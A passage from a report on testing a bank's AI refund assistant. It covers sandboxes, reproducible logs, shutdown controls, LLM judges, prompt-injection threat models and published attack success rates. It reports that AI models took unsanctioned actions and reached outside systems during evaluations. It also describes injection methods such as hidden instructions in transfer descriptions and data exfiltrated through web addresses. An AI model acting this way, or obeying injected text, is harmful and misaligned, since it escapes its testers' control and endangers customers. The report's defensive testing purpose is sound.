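A sandbox can also lack isolation by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases where the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. An evaluation partner had built the test environments, and the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environments connected. Before each series of tests, a bank should therefore try to reach the internet and its own live systems from inside the sandbox and confirm that every attempt fails.

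Models seem to differ in how often they do this. AISI tested seven models and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them over 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These counts can't predict how often the refund assistant would take such actions, since most of them came from one sustained effort by one agent, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in a later version of Mythos. The next model won't necessarily behave better, though, so the bank shouldn't rely on a model's behavior to keep a test contained.

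An unrealistic environment can itself provoke such behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't complete the task within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, though some agents did so even when they had what they needed. The simulation study also notes that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. If a bug made the dummy ledger reject every refund, the assistant might try things it would rarely try in service. The bank should first have a person complete each test task using only the assistant's permitted tools.

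### Logs that can reproduce a failure

Suppose a tester finds that the assistant has paid Reyes twice. The final reply, "I've refunded your $35 fee", gives no clue to the cause. Díaz and colleagues recommend logging the inputs, the tools an agent used, the parameters it passed, the outputs and, ideally, the intermediate reasoning. To reproduce the failure, the bank needs somewhat more:

- the exact model version, its temperature and other settings, and the system prompt in force
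- the full conversation and the identity attached to the login session
- the text of every retrieved passage, since a link may later lead to a revised document
- each tool call in order, with its parameters, reply, error message and time
- anything the filters blocked or changed
- the ledger's balances before and after

With this record, an engineer can restore the dummy ledger, drop the same confirmation and run the conversation again. The assistant's outputs vary, so it may behave correctly this time, and the engineer should repeat the run, perhaps 50 times. If 20 of the runs end in a double payment, the lost confirmation is a reliable trigger, and the bank can repeat the test to check a repair. It can't do this once the supplier withdraws that version of the model, so it has good reason to investigate promptly.

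Complete logs are easy to keep while the customers are fictitious. In a pilot, they contain real conversations and account details, and Díaz and colleagues warn that the logs need protection. If privacy staff remove the retrieved text from them, the bank may notice wrong refunds but be unable to explain them. The bank should test for this in the sandbox by using the pilot's reduced log, planting a fault, and asking an engineer who didn't plant it to find the cause from the log alone.

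Testers can also use old logs to find what they missed at the time. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August 2026, in transcripts from January. Its first search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, but not the set containing that incident.

### Shutting the test down

The bank needs to be able to stop the assistant without its cooperation. A refund request may still be waiting in a queue after the model that sent it has stopped, so the operator should also cancel the assistant's credentials, close its network connections and halt the queue, while preserving the logs. Someone with the authority to do this should be available whenever a test is running.

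How quickly a test can be stopped depends on how quickly monitoring detects a problem. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI is now adding monitoring that tracks an evaluation as it runs and can block actions. For the refund assistant, a simple program could stop the test if the dummy ledger recorded two refunds for one fee or if a planted phrase appeared under the wrong login.

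The stop control is better tested while the assistant is in the middle of a task. Testers often try it on an idle system, where it is almost certain to work. They could instead stop the assistant after it has requested a refund but before the ledger has confirmed it. The bank can then see whether the customer receives the money once, twice or not at all, and whether the employee who takes over the conversation can tell which happened.

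## Testing for wrong and unreliable output

Once the sandbox works, the bank can ask the refund assistant questions and grade its replies. The bank needs test questions that resemble its real traffic, a way to score each kind of mistake, and graders who can get through thousands of answers. Grading takes the most labour, so many organisations hand much of it to a second language model. That model also makes mistakes, and its error rate can be higher than the assistant's.

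### Building the test set

Public benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, are little help here. The Singapore AI Safety Institute warns in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* that a model with strong scores may still fail once an organisation adds its own data, filters and retrieval. Testers in Singapore's 2025 pilot rarely used benchmarks except to check for offensive or dangerous content, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Most had to make their own test data, and testers in 13 of the 17 projects found this difficult.

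The best source of test cases for the refund assistant is the bank's old call-centre conversations, with invented customers in place of the real ones. The bank might draw 1,000 at random, so that common questions are as common in the test as in real traffic, because Limit A allows 1% of answers in that traffic to be materially wrong. Experts then write down the correct outcome for each case. They need details such as the account, the fee and the date, because "Can I get this fee back?" has no correct answer without them. *Grounding Legal Research*, by the testing firm Resaro, describes the same problem with a Singapore legal research assistant, where a small change in how a question was framed could change the right answer.

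A random draw contains few difficult cases, so the bank might add 300 edge cases, such as a fee it reversed and then charged again, or a joint account whose owners disagree. It might also add 200 out-of-scope questions, such as how to apply for another bank's credit card. It should score the three groups separately. If the assistant got 1% of the ordinary cases and 20% of the edge cases wrong, the pooled rate for those two groups would be 5.4%, which would not be a good estimate of the error rate in real traffic because the test contains a larger share of edge cases.

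Language models can produce extra test cases with little effort. One tester in the Singapore pilot had a model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot, and HKMA suggests working backwards from product brochures to the questions that different kinds of customer might ask. This method misses some of what real customers ask. The document always answers a question written from it, usually in the same vocabulary, but real customers use phrases like "the $35 thing" and ask some questions that no document answers.

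Each language also needs enough test cases to be scored separately. A Hong Kong bank found that an early version of its chatbot performed unevenly across English, Traditional Chinese and Simplified Chinese, a difference that an average score would have hidden.

Finally, the bank should keep part of the test set away from the developers. Hong Kong's banks typically held back about 10% of their data for a final test. If developers can see the failed cases, they tend to rewrite the instructions until those cases pass, and the score is then a poor measure of how well the system answers new questions.

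### Scoring the answers

| Measure | How to score it | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Factual support | Share of claims that the bank's documents or account data back up | False claims supported by an outdated document |
| Completeness | Share of required facts that appear in the answer | One missing fact that matters more than the rest |
| Correct refusal | Share of answerable questions refused, and share of out-of-scope questions answered | Excessive caution or excessive helpfulness, if the bank reports only one of the two |
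| Consistency | Share of cases decided correctly in every one of ten runs | Little, though repeats say nothing about new questions |
| Delay | Typical response time, and the time that the slowest 5% exceed | Waits under heavier traffic than the test produced |
| Cost | Total cost per resolved conversation, including staff time | The later cost of putting mistakes right |

AI Verify Foundation notes that faithfulness, a common measure of factual support, can mean either that the source backs up the answer or only that it doesn't contradict it. If the assistant promises a refund within three days and the fee policy doesn't mention timing, the promise fails under the first definition and passes under the second. The bank should use the first, because documents often don't contradict an invented promise. An answer that quotes last year's fee from last year's policy can pass even under the first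 definition and still be wrong, so graders need the correct answer as well as the passage the assistant retrieved.

To test whether answers are complete, the bank could borrow a method that Resaro used on a program that drafts accounts of suspected money laundering. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) explains that the testers extracted the amounts, dates, names and critical instructions from each draft and compared them with a reference. Precision is the share of stated facts that are correct, and recall is the share of required facts that appear. Recall usually counts every fact equally, which can be misleading. A reply that explains a fee correctly but omits the deadline for disputing it might contain four of five required facts and score 80% for recall. The bank should mark some facts as essential and fail any answer that omits one of them.

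Refusal scores depend on the denominator used. For Changi Airport's chatbot, testers in Singapore measured the share of refused requests that it should have answered. Suppose the refund assistant refuses 50 of 1,000 answerable questions and 190 of 200 out-of-scope ones. By that measure, 21% of its refusals are wrong. If the test had only 20 out-of-scope questions and the assistant refused 19, the figure would be 72%. Reporting separate error rates for answerable and out-of-scope questions avoids this problem, because neither rate depends on the mix of questions. In both tests, the assistant refuses 5% of the questions it should answer and answers 5% of those it should refuse.

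Similarly worded answers can still be inconsistent. Standard Chartered's testers compared repeated drafts of client emails using cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. Two replies that differ only by the word "not" can score as nearly identical, so the bank should compare the assistant's decisions across drafts. Resaro tested its legal assistant by repeating identical questions and by varying them with typos, synonyms, filler words and changes of tone that preserved their meaning.

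Repeated runs can also help locate a fault. Suppose the bank runs 200 cases ten times each and gets 20 wrong answers, a rate of 1%. If the errors are scattered at random, about 19 different cases will contain one. If they are fully concentrated, two cases will fail every time. Concentrated errors suggest a missing or misleading document, which the bank can correct. Scattered errors suggest variation in the model and are harder to remove.

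The HKMA lists average response time as a chatbot measure, but an average can hide long waits. If 95 replies take two seconds and five take 30, the average is only 3.4 seconds, yet one customer in 20 waits 30 seconds and may give up. Testers also have to weigh speed against accuracy. A Hong Kong bank found that a smaller model took about half as long as a larger one from the same family and achieved about 80% of its performance. Whether the smaller model is the better choice depends on what gets worse, since clumsier wording would matter much less than wrong refunds.

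Model fees can be a minor part of the cost. If they are 4 cents per conversation and the assistant resolves 80% of conversations, they come to 5 cents per resolved conversation. If each unresolved conversation takes $5 of staff time, that adds $1.25 per resolved conversation.

### Testing the steps behind the answer

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, divide the failures of an application with retrieval into bad retrieval, which leads to well-written answers based on the wrong evidence, and bad generation, which leads to answers that ignore or go beyond the right evidence. A grader who sees only the final answer can't tell the two apart.

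Suppose the refund assistant gives 21 wrong answers in 1,000. Testers check the logs and find that it retrieved the correct passage 950 times and answered wrongly in five of those cases. In the other 50 cases, it gave 16 wrong answers. About three quarters of the mistakes therefore come from the 5% of cases where retrieval failed, so improving the search would help much more than rewriting the assistant's instructions. Testers can also use the logs to find the 34 answers that were correct by luck, even though retrieval had failed.

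Changi General Hospital in Singapore had an application that summarised reports on bowel examinations and recommended when each patient should have the next one. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe tested it using about 100 old reports, for which medical experts had recorded the correct facts and recommendations. The hospital adjusted the application to list eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, in a fixed format. SoftServe checked those facts against the experts' versions and then checked the recommendation. It also wrote the medical guideline as ordinary code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

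Some recommendations were right even though the application got a fact wrong. Several findings can lead to the same advice, so an error in one doesn't always change the recommendation. Testing the recommendations alone would have missed these errors.

The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time and very little spending on models. It also exposed gaps in the test. SoftServe's version of the guideline lacked some edge cases, and the testers concluded that 100 reports couldn't capture the variety of real ones.

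Another of SoftServe's checks needed no expert answer. If the application found no growths of a certain type, it shouldn't have listed a size for the largest one. The bank could write similar checks for the refund assistant. If the assistant finds no wrongly charged fee, the conversation shouldn't end in a refund, and if it promises $35, the dummy ledger should show a matching $35 entry. These checks take little enough effort to run on every conversation, including in a pilot.

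### Using a language model as a judge

Testers can't use ordinary code to check whether a truthful explanation would leave a customer with the wrong impression. For questions like this, they often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. In the Singapore pilot, 13 or 14 of the 17 projects used one (AI Verify Foundation's text and table give different counts), and about as many used human reviewers.

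The usual reason for using LLM judges instead of human graders is cost. In a guest article in the pilot's report, PwC, which builds testing tools around LLM judges, calls it "nearly impossible" to get statistically meaningful results from human graders. That is an exaggeration for a single test, because experts could grade 1,000 answers in 50 hours at three minutes per answer. The argument is stronger when the bank has to repeat the test after every change.

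AI judges can make basic mistakes. Aveni (2026), which makes AI software for financial firms, found that a judge could mark an empty field as correct when the reference contained a value, or too readily accept two numbers as equivalent. Both mistakes would be serious in a bank. Aveni therefore uses automated grading to screen answers and has people do the final check. PwC also warns that a judge may be biased if it uses the same model as the application or a related one, though PwC hasn't observed this in its own assessments.

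The judge's instructions should contain the bank's definition of a materially wrong answer and the same worked examples that human graders use. HKMA gives a sample prompt that tells the judge to score fairness from 1 to 5. Such scores can reveal patterns, but the bank has to count failures to apply a failure limit, so it would need to decide in advance which scores fail. Ragas, another firm in the Singapore pilot, recommends a simple pass or fail where the boundary is clear. It also asks human reviewers to record their reasons, which developers can use to improve the judge.

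AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how Guardrails AI tested a copy of Changi Airport's chatbot with about 100 generated conversations on each topic. One automated judge split each reply into separate claims and looked for support for each in the airport's documents. Two others checked for toxic language and unnecessary refusals. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of changes before the judges' decisions matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport. Human reviewers then checked a sample from every topic. Guardrails AI used the airport's documents both to write the questions and to check the answers, so this method would miss errors in the documents.

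To calibrate its judge, the bank has experts grade a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two experts should grade each answer independently, with a third settling disagreements. Comparing their decisions with the judge's gives two numbers:

- sensitivity, the share of wrong answers that the judge flags
- specificity, the share of correct answers that the judge passes

Overall agreement is much less useful. If 2% of answers are wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 98% of the time.

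Sensitivity is hard to measure because wrong answers are scarce. At a 2% error rate, experts would have to read about 5,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones. The bank can instead create wrong answers by changing a fee or deleting a deadline, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the bank should also include as many real mistakes as it can find.

### Correcting the judge's count

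Suppose the judge flags 48 of 1,000 answers, and calibration gave a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The assistant's error rate isn't 4.8%, because the flagged answers include false alarms. They consist of 90% of the wrong answers plus 3% of the correct ones:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

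true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.048 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.018 / 0.87, or about 2.1%. The assistant fails limit A because its rate of wrong answers is roughly twice the permitted rate. Of the 48 flagged answers, about 19 are actually wrong and about 29 are false alarms. The judge missed about two other wrong answers.

This estimate is imprecise. With only 1,000 answers, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.5% and 3.6%. The estimate also depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the specificity were 0.96, the corrected rate would be 0.9%, and the assistant would pass. If it were 0.98, the rate would be 3.2%. Experts would need to grade about 1,100 correct answers to know the specificity to within one percentage point.

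Having experts read only the 48 flagged answers takes much less work. If they confirm that 19 are wrong, the false alarms no longer affect the estimate. Dividing 19 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.90 accounts for the mistakes it missed and gives about 21 wrong answers in 1,000. That is 2.1% again, but on much firmer evidence. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would have less than a 1% chance of giving 19 or more wrong answers in 1,000.

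The correction also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the test answers as it was during calibration. A negative result is one sign that it isn't. If the judge flagged only 20 of the 1,000 answers, the formula would give about −1.1%, because the judge should have raised around 30 false alarms even if every answer were correct. The bank should recalibrate whenever it changes the judge's instructions or underlying model.

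### What the Hong Kong banks measured

The first cohort of HKMA's sandbox ran from early 2025 to 31 October 2025 (HKMA, 2025). Ten banks tested 15 uses in risk management, fraud and customer service. They tried more detailed instructions, retrieval and fine-tuning (training an existing model further on examples of the task). They evaluated the results with precision, recall, word-overlap measures, LLM judges, and feedback from staff and customers. A larger programme, described in HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, followed in 2026.

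One bank fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, to write suspicious transaction reports, which alert the authorities to possible money laundering. The bank scored the drafts with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure, from 0 to 1, how much a text's words and short phrases overlap with those in a text written by a person. It judged the original model's output too poor to score. With better instructions and some examples, both scores were still below 0.02. After fine-tuning on 1,000 annotated reports, both exceeded 0.86, and HKMA calls the model "a viable tool for augmenting investigative workflows".

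The scores show that the model had learned to write like the bank's investigators, but not that its reports were true. Suppose the reference reads "The customer sent $9,500 to an account in Cyprus on 3 March". A draft with $95,000 instead would share 11 of the 12 words, while a correct but reworded draft could share far fewer. In a money-laundering report, a wrong amount is a much worse fault than different wording. Resaro's comparison of names, dates and amounts would have caught the error.

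The size of the jump also needs an explanation. Words like "the" and "customer" are usually enough to give two English reports on the same subject an overlap of more than 2%, so the low scores may partly reflect a mismatch in format or in how the bank calculated them. Scores above 0.86 are unusual for free text and suggest that the reports follow a fairly rigid template. HKMA doesn't say how many reports were in the test.

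Another bank used an LLM judge to compare successive versions of a small model that looked for investment opportunities in the news. Across 500 articles, the judge rated the third version higher than the second in about 70% of cases, both for its logic and for its coverage of industries. This is reasonable evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how many analyses were sound, because the judge can rate one wrong analysis above another. The bank also calculated "hit rates", which measure agreement with a larger model's analysis.

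A third trial tested a chatbot for bias with pairs of questions that were identical except for one attribute, such as the customer's age or nationality. The bank replaced any mention of the attribute in the replies with a placeholder so the graders couldn't react to it. It then compared over 500 results for wording, meaning, clarity and tone. HKMA explains the method but doesn't report the outcome.

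The bank could test the refund assistant the same way, by submitting the same fee dispute under two customer names. It would have to compare the decisions, since a refund and a polite refusal can share most of their words. It would also need to repeat identical disputes to measure how much the assistant's answers vary when nothing has changed. Only differences larger than that variation are evidence of bias.

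HKMA's headline results are about time and user satisfaction. Preparing suspicious transaction reports and case narratives took 30–80% less time, and the time to process a memo fell from one day to about five minutes. Users rated 86% of outputs favourably and considered over 70% of credit assessments valuable references. These results are useful, but HKMA doesn't say how many people gave ratings or whether the time savings include checking the drafts. People also don't necessarily notice errors when they rate an answer. For example, if the refund assistant wrongly tells a customer that a loan payment can wait, the customer will probably be pleased with the reply.

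The report includes very little information on how often the applications failed. It defines a hallucination rate for chatbots, the frequency of fabricated or unverifiable answers, but its text gives no figure for any bank. Nine of the ten banks published separate fact sheets or supplementary reports, but HKMA notes that these don't necessarily represent its views. The first cohort is a good source of methods and of evidence that banks can save time, but a bank can't use HKMA's report to predict its own error rate.

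### What Singapore's testers learned

In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, 16 specialist outside firms tested 17 applications. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five were for the public. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

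The organisers didn't ask for access to the results, so the pilot can't show how reliable the applications were. It is useful for what the participants learned about testing, and many of those lessons concern context. A customer service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies had to avoid offending local religious and racial sensitivities, which a general safety benchmark might not cover. Testers of the airport's chatbot changed their priorities midway, after simulated conversations revealed recurring patterns they hadn't planned for.

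The participants also underestimated how much they would need human experts. Experts had to choose the risks, define a good answer, label the test data, check the judges and interpret the results. At Changi General Hospital, SoftServe struggled to get busy doctors to help each time it wanted to test a small improvement. The bank should expect the same difficulty with its complaints specialists and reserve their time before testing starts.

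Specialist testers can also misjudge how many prompts a test needs. To be 99.99% confident of seeing a failure at least once when it occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts. Guardrails AI's co-founder writes in a guest article that about 10,000 are enough, but that many would give only a 63% chance.

AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. It provides no test environment, so it isn't a sandbox in this report's sense. Instead, it introduces deployers and testers to each other, and they run the tests on their own systems. AI Verify Foundation allows them three months to finish the tests and a public case study. Its *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) puts the total at 30 applications by May 2026, which matches the pilot's 17 plus the latest 13. Those 13 include several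 agents and a chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance.

The case studies still omit the test results, and AI Verify Foundation and IMDA don't certify the applications. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit testing firms, which may make their methods more consistent. But accreditation applies to the firm, so a bank told that an accredited firm tested an application still won't know how well the application did.

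## Testing for security failures

The tests described so far estimate how often the refund assistant fails when honest customers use it. An attacker looks for one input that makes it fail, then uses that input repeatedly.

An odd phrase might make the assistant pay an undeserved refund half the time. If honest customers never type it, it won't appear in a random sample of 1,000 old conversations, and the assistant can meet limit A comfortably. But an attacker who finds the phrase and uses it in 40 conversations will collect about 20 refunds, worth up to $1,000. Because attackers choose their inputs, an average over ordinary traffic is a poor measure of security, and testers have to search for the worst inputs.

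Correcting a misleading page in the bank's fee policy stops the errors from that page, but an attacker can respond to a blocked phrase by trying another.

### Drawing a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack an application, how they could reach it and what they could achieve. For an application built on a language model, the bank can start by asking who can supply text to the model.

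| Text the model reads | Who can write it | What an attacker might want |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's messages | The customer, or a thief with the customer's password | Undeserved refunds or account details |
| Transfer descriptions | Anyone who sends the customer money | To mislead the customer through the bank's own assistant |
| Emails that the customer pastes in | A shop, or a fraudster posing as one | The same |
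| The fee policy and other retrieved documents | Staff with editing rights, or a thief with their login | Wrong answers or refunds for every customer |

The bank then lists what the model can read and do. The refund assistant can both read private data and act for the user, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes any agent with both abilities as exposed to prompt injection.

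Combining these answers can change what the bank tests. Refunds go only to the customer's own account, so a stranger who hides instructions in a transfer description can't collect the money. The stranger is more likely to try to get the assistant to give the customer a phone number for a fake fraud department. Testers who checked only the ledger would miss this attack.

A threat model should also state what attackers can't do. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier studies for giving attackers full control of web pages. In their tests, attackers could add text only where ordinary users can, such as in forum comments, and couldn't change the user's request or the agent's instructions. The bank's equivalent is a stranger who can send a transfer but can't edit the system prompt. Anyone who could edit it would already have broken into the bank, which is a matter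 for conventional security testing.

### The failures to look for

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. A customer might claim to be a bank engineer and order the assistant to approve a refund. If permissions are set correctly, this customer can gain only what their own login allows. Customers may also get the assistant to reveal its system prompt, so the bank shouldn't put passwords or other secrets in it.

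Indirect injection is usually more dangerous than direct injection because the attacker doesn't need a login and the victim is somebody else. A single attack can also reach many victims. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions, sent to a thousand inboxes, that could hijack every agent that summarises it.

Reco, a security vendor, describes a case similar to the refund assistant's. Its testers planted a false internal note in a customer record that a sales agent would read. The agent, which ran on Claude Fable 5, looked up an unrelated company's deals even though its system prompt prohibited it from following instructions in such records. One success, reported by a firm that sells protection, can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a system prompt is not a reliable barrier. In the bank's design, the account tool takes the customer's identity from the login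 session, so the equivalent request would return nothing.

Data disclosure doesn't always show up in the assistant's reply. An attacker can trick an agent into putting private data in a web address and then visiting it, according to a Google explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison says attackers often exploit such side effects of an agent's actions. The bank should therefore search for its planted phrases in tool requests and outgoing network traffic as well as in conversations.

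Another failure occurs when other software uses the model's output without checking it. Suppose the assistant adds a summary of each conversation to the case notes, which staff read in a web browser. If the browser treats the summary as part of the page's code, a customer who gets the assistant to repeat some code could run it on an employee's computer. Developers have guarded against this in text from web forms for decades, but they may forget to do so for text from their own assistant. Testers can ask the assistant to write a harmless formatting command and check that it appears in the notes as plain text.

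Excessive permissions make every other failure worse. The refund tool might be able to pay any account, for instance, because the bank first built it for another department. Testers can check permissions by replacing the model with a short script that requests a refund above the limit, a second refund of the same fee and another customer's record. Every request should fail every time. This test assumes that an attacker controls the model completely, so the result remains valid when the supplier updates the model, as long as the tools stay the same.

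### Red teams, attack sets and adaptive attackers

Red-teaming means having people attack a system as an adversary would. The bank's red team should include both someone who knows refund fraud and someone who knows language models. The bank should give the team the system prompt and the filters' rules, because real attackers can spend months working these out and the team may have only two weeks.

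An automated attack set is a fixed list of attacks that a program runs against each version. The security firm Gray Swan built one with government institutes and model developers. Anthropic says it has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked across several models. Such sets are easy to rerun and useful for comparing versions. However, Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions typically do worse, because people tailored attacks to them. A newer model may therefore score better partly because nobody has yet written attacks for it.

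An adaptive attacker changes its approach after seeing what failed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 by giving an automated attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. In results from November 2025, 8.0% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, compared with 1.4% with Anthropic's newest safeguards. These rates are for individual attempts, so the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts in an environment succeeds can be much higher.

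Testers should record what the model tried to do as well as what happened. Suppose the red team makes 200 attempts to get an undeserved refund. The model requests the refund in 30 of them, ordinary code blocks 26 of those requests, and the bank pays the other four. The attack success rate is 2%, but the attempt rate is 15%. If the bank later loosened the code's checks, the success rate could rise to 15% even though the model hadn't changed.

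Testers should calculate the success rate from the ledger, the network records and the planted phrases where possible. A hidden instruction can also mislead an LLM judge that reads the transcript, so Liao and colleagues used scripts to check whether attacks had succeeded. They used a judge only to estimate how often agents attempted the attacker's task.

The bank also has to test its defences on honest customers. A crude filter could mistake a sensible request, such as "Ignore my last message, I meant the June fee", for an attack. If the filter wrongly blocked 1% of conversations, it would turn away 1,000 honest customers a month. Testers should try both attacks and honest requests in every language the assistant supports. UK AISI describes a joint exercise in which testers from several governments checked agents for data leakage, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses, partly because agents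 need to work securely across languages.

### How repeated attempts add up

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% after ten attempts and 87% after 100. A hundred attempts might not be noticeable in the refund assistant's traffic.

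Independence is a simplification, and measured results can differ greatly from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded after different numbers of attempts:

| Attempts | Formula, starting from 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

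The formula overestimates the risk here, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks on the refund assistant might always succeed in two of 100 scenarios and never succeed in the other 98. They would then succeed in 2% of scenarios whether the bank made one attempt in each or 100. To discover this, the bank would need to repeat attacks within each scenario, as it did with its repeated questions.

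The formula can also underestimate the risk. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an adaptive attacker learns which approaches nearly worked. Once an attack succeeds, the attacker can reuse or sell it, and its success rate may then be close to 100%. The formula is best used as a warning about low rates, not as a forecast of how many attacks will succeed.

### What RedTeamCUA found

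Liao and colleagues tested computer-use agents, which operate a computer, usually by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Their test environment combined a virtual computer, which they could reset after every run, with private copies of a file-sharing service, a forum and a chat platform. They could therefore follow an attack from a forum comment to a deleted file on the user's computer without involving any real website.

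The testers combined nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software, with 24 goals an attacker might have, such as stealing files or shutting down a service. With two versions of each task and two forms of each attack, this made 864 cases. They ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

In the 2025 results, attacks succeeded in 66.2% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 42.9% against the computer-use version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lowest rate was 7.6%, for OpenAI's Operator, which asked for the user's approval before critical actions. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 92.5% of cases, which means that many attacks failed because it lacked the skill to complete the task.

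These runs began with the agent already on the page that contained the attack. Liao and colleagues also tested 50 of the most successful attacks with agents that started the task from the beginning. The success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 100% to 50%, mostly because the agent never reached the page or couldn't finish the attacker's task. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable agent, rarely had these problems, and attacks on it succeeded in 38 of 46 cases (83%). Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 25 of 50 cases, and it recognised the attack in the other 25.

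A more capable agent can therefore be easier to exploit, unless its defences improve as well. The 50% and 83% figures aren't estimates of how often attacks succeed in general, because the researchers chose attacks that had worked well. But the comparison between starting points is useful for any application. The bank should place hidden text directly in a transaction that the refund assistant is about to read, and separately measure how often the assistant would open such a transaction. Otherwise, the assistant could appear to have resisted an attack that it never saw.

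Attacks also succeeded most often on the chat platform. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust direct messages more than public comments, and that sending data seems more natural in a chat. The bank's tests should therefore include text that appears to come from colleagues, such as internal case notes.

Extra defences did little in these 50 cases. The best detector caught only 30% of the injections. A system prompt that warned the agent about injections left the success rate near 50% for both agents. Commercial defences have improved since, but these results are a good reason to test a purchased filter on the bank's own scenarios before relying on it.

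### Attack success rates in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 models have become much harder to attack in some settings. The rates below come from Anthropic's system cards and Gray Swan's benchmark. VentureBeat reported the rates for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported those for the later models.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
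| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, in Anthropic's own software | Not stated | 0% across 129 scenarios |

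The results for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, so a bank can't apply a single number from a system card to its own application.

The zero for Opus 5 is strong evidence of progress on browser attacks. Still, if 1% of similar scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would miss all of them about 27% of the time. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the publicly available Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in every injection evaluation and is the company's most robust model yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. *The Decoder* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection, which matches David C's view.

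A bank will find it hard to compare suppliers using their published injection results. A May 2026 review by VentureBeat found that Anthropic published rates for four settings and, for some of them, for repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A supplier that publishes an unflattering rate isn't necessarily less secure than one that publishes nothing, so the bank should run the same attacks on each model it is considering.

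### Singapore's AI Agents Sandbox

Singapore's government has tested computer-use agents on public services. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) summarises the AI Agents Sandbox, which three government agencies and Google launched in August 2025. The sandbox ran for about four months, and the partners published their findings in May 2026. It is separate from the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which added agents, data leakage and prompt injection to its scope in July 2025, according to Techgoondu (2025).

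The first of its three uses was checking government websites for faults. The testers planted inactive pages, filler text and links to unfinished versions of the site, and the agent correctly identified them. Planting faults is a good method because testers know the right answers in advance. But estimating reliability also requires knowing how many faults they planted and how many false alarms the agent raised, and the agency's summary includes neither.

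In the second use, agents tested chatbots for safety by typing prompts into them and collecting the replies. They entered the prompts with almost perfect accuracy, even in different languages, according to Fintech News Singapore. This measures how well they operated the chatbots, not how well an agent can judge whether a reply is safe. Early in the trial, the model's own content filters interrupted the tests by blocking prompts that looked harmful. The bank could have the same problem if it used a commercial model to generate attacks, so it should agree on suitable access with the supplier beforehand.

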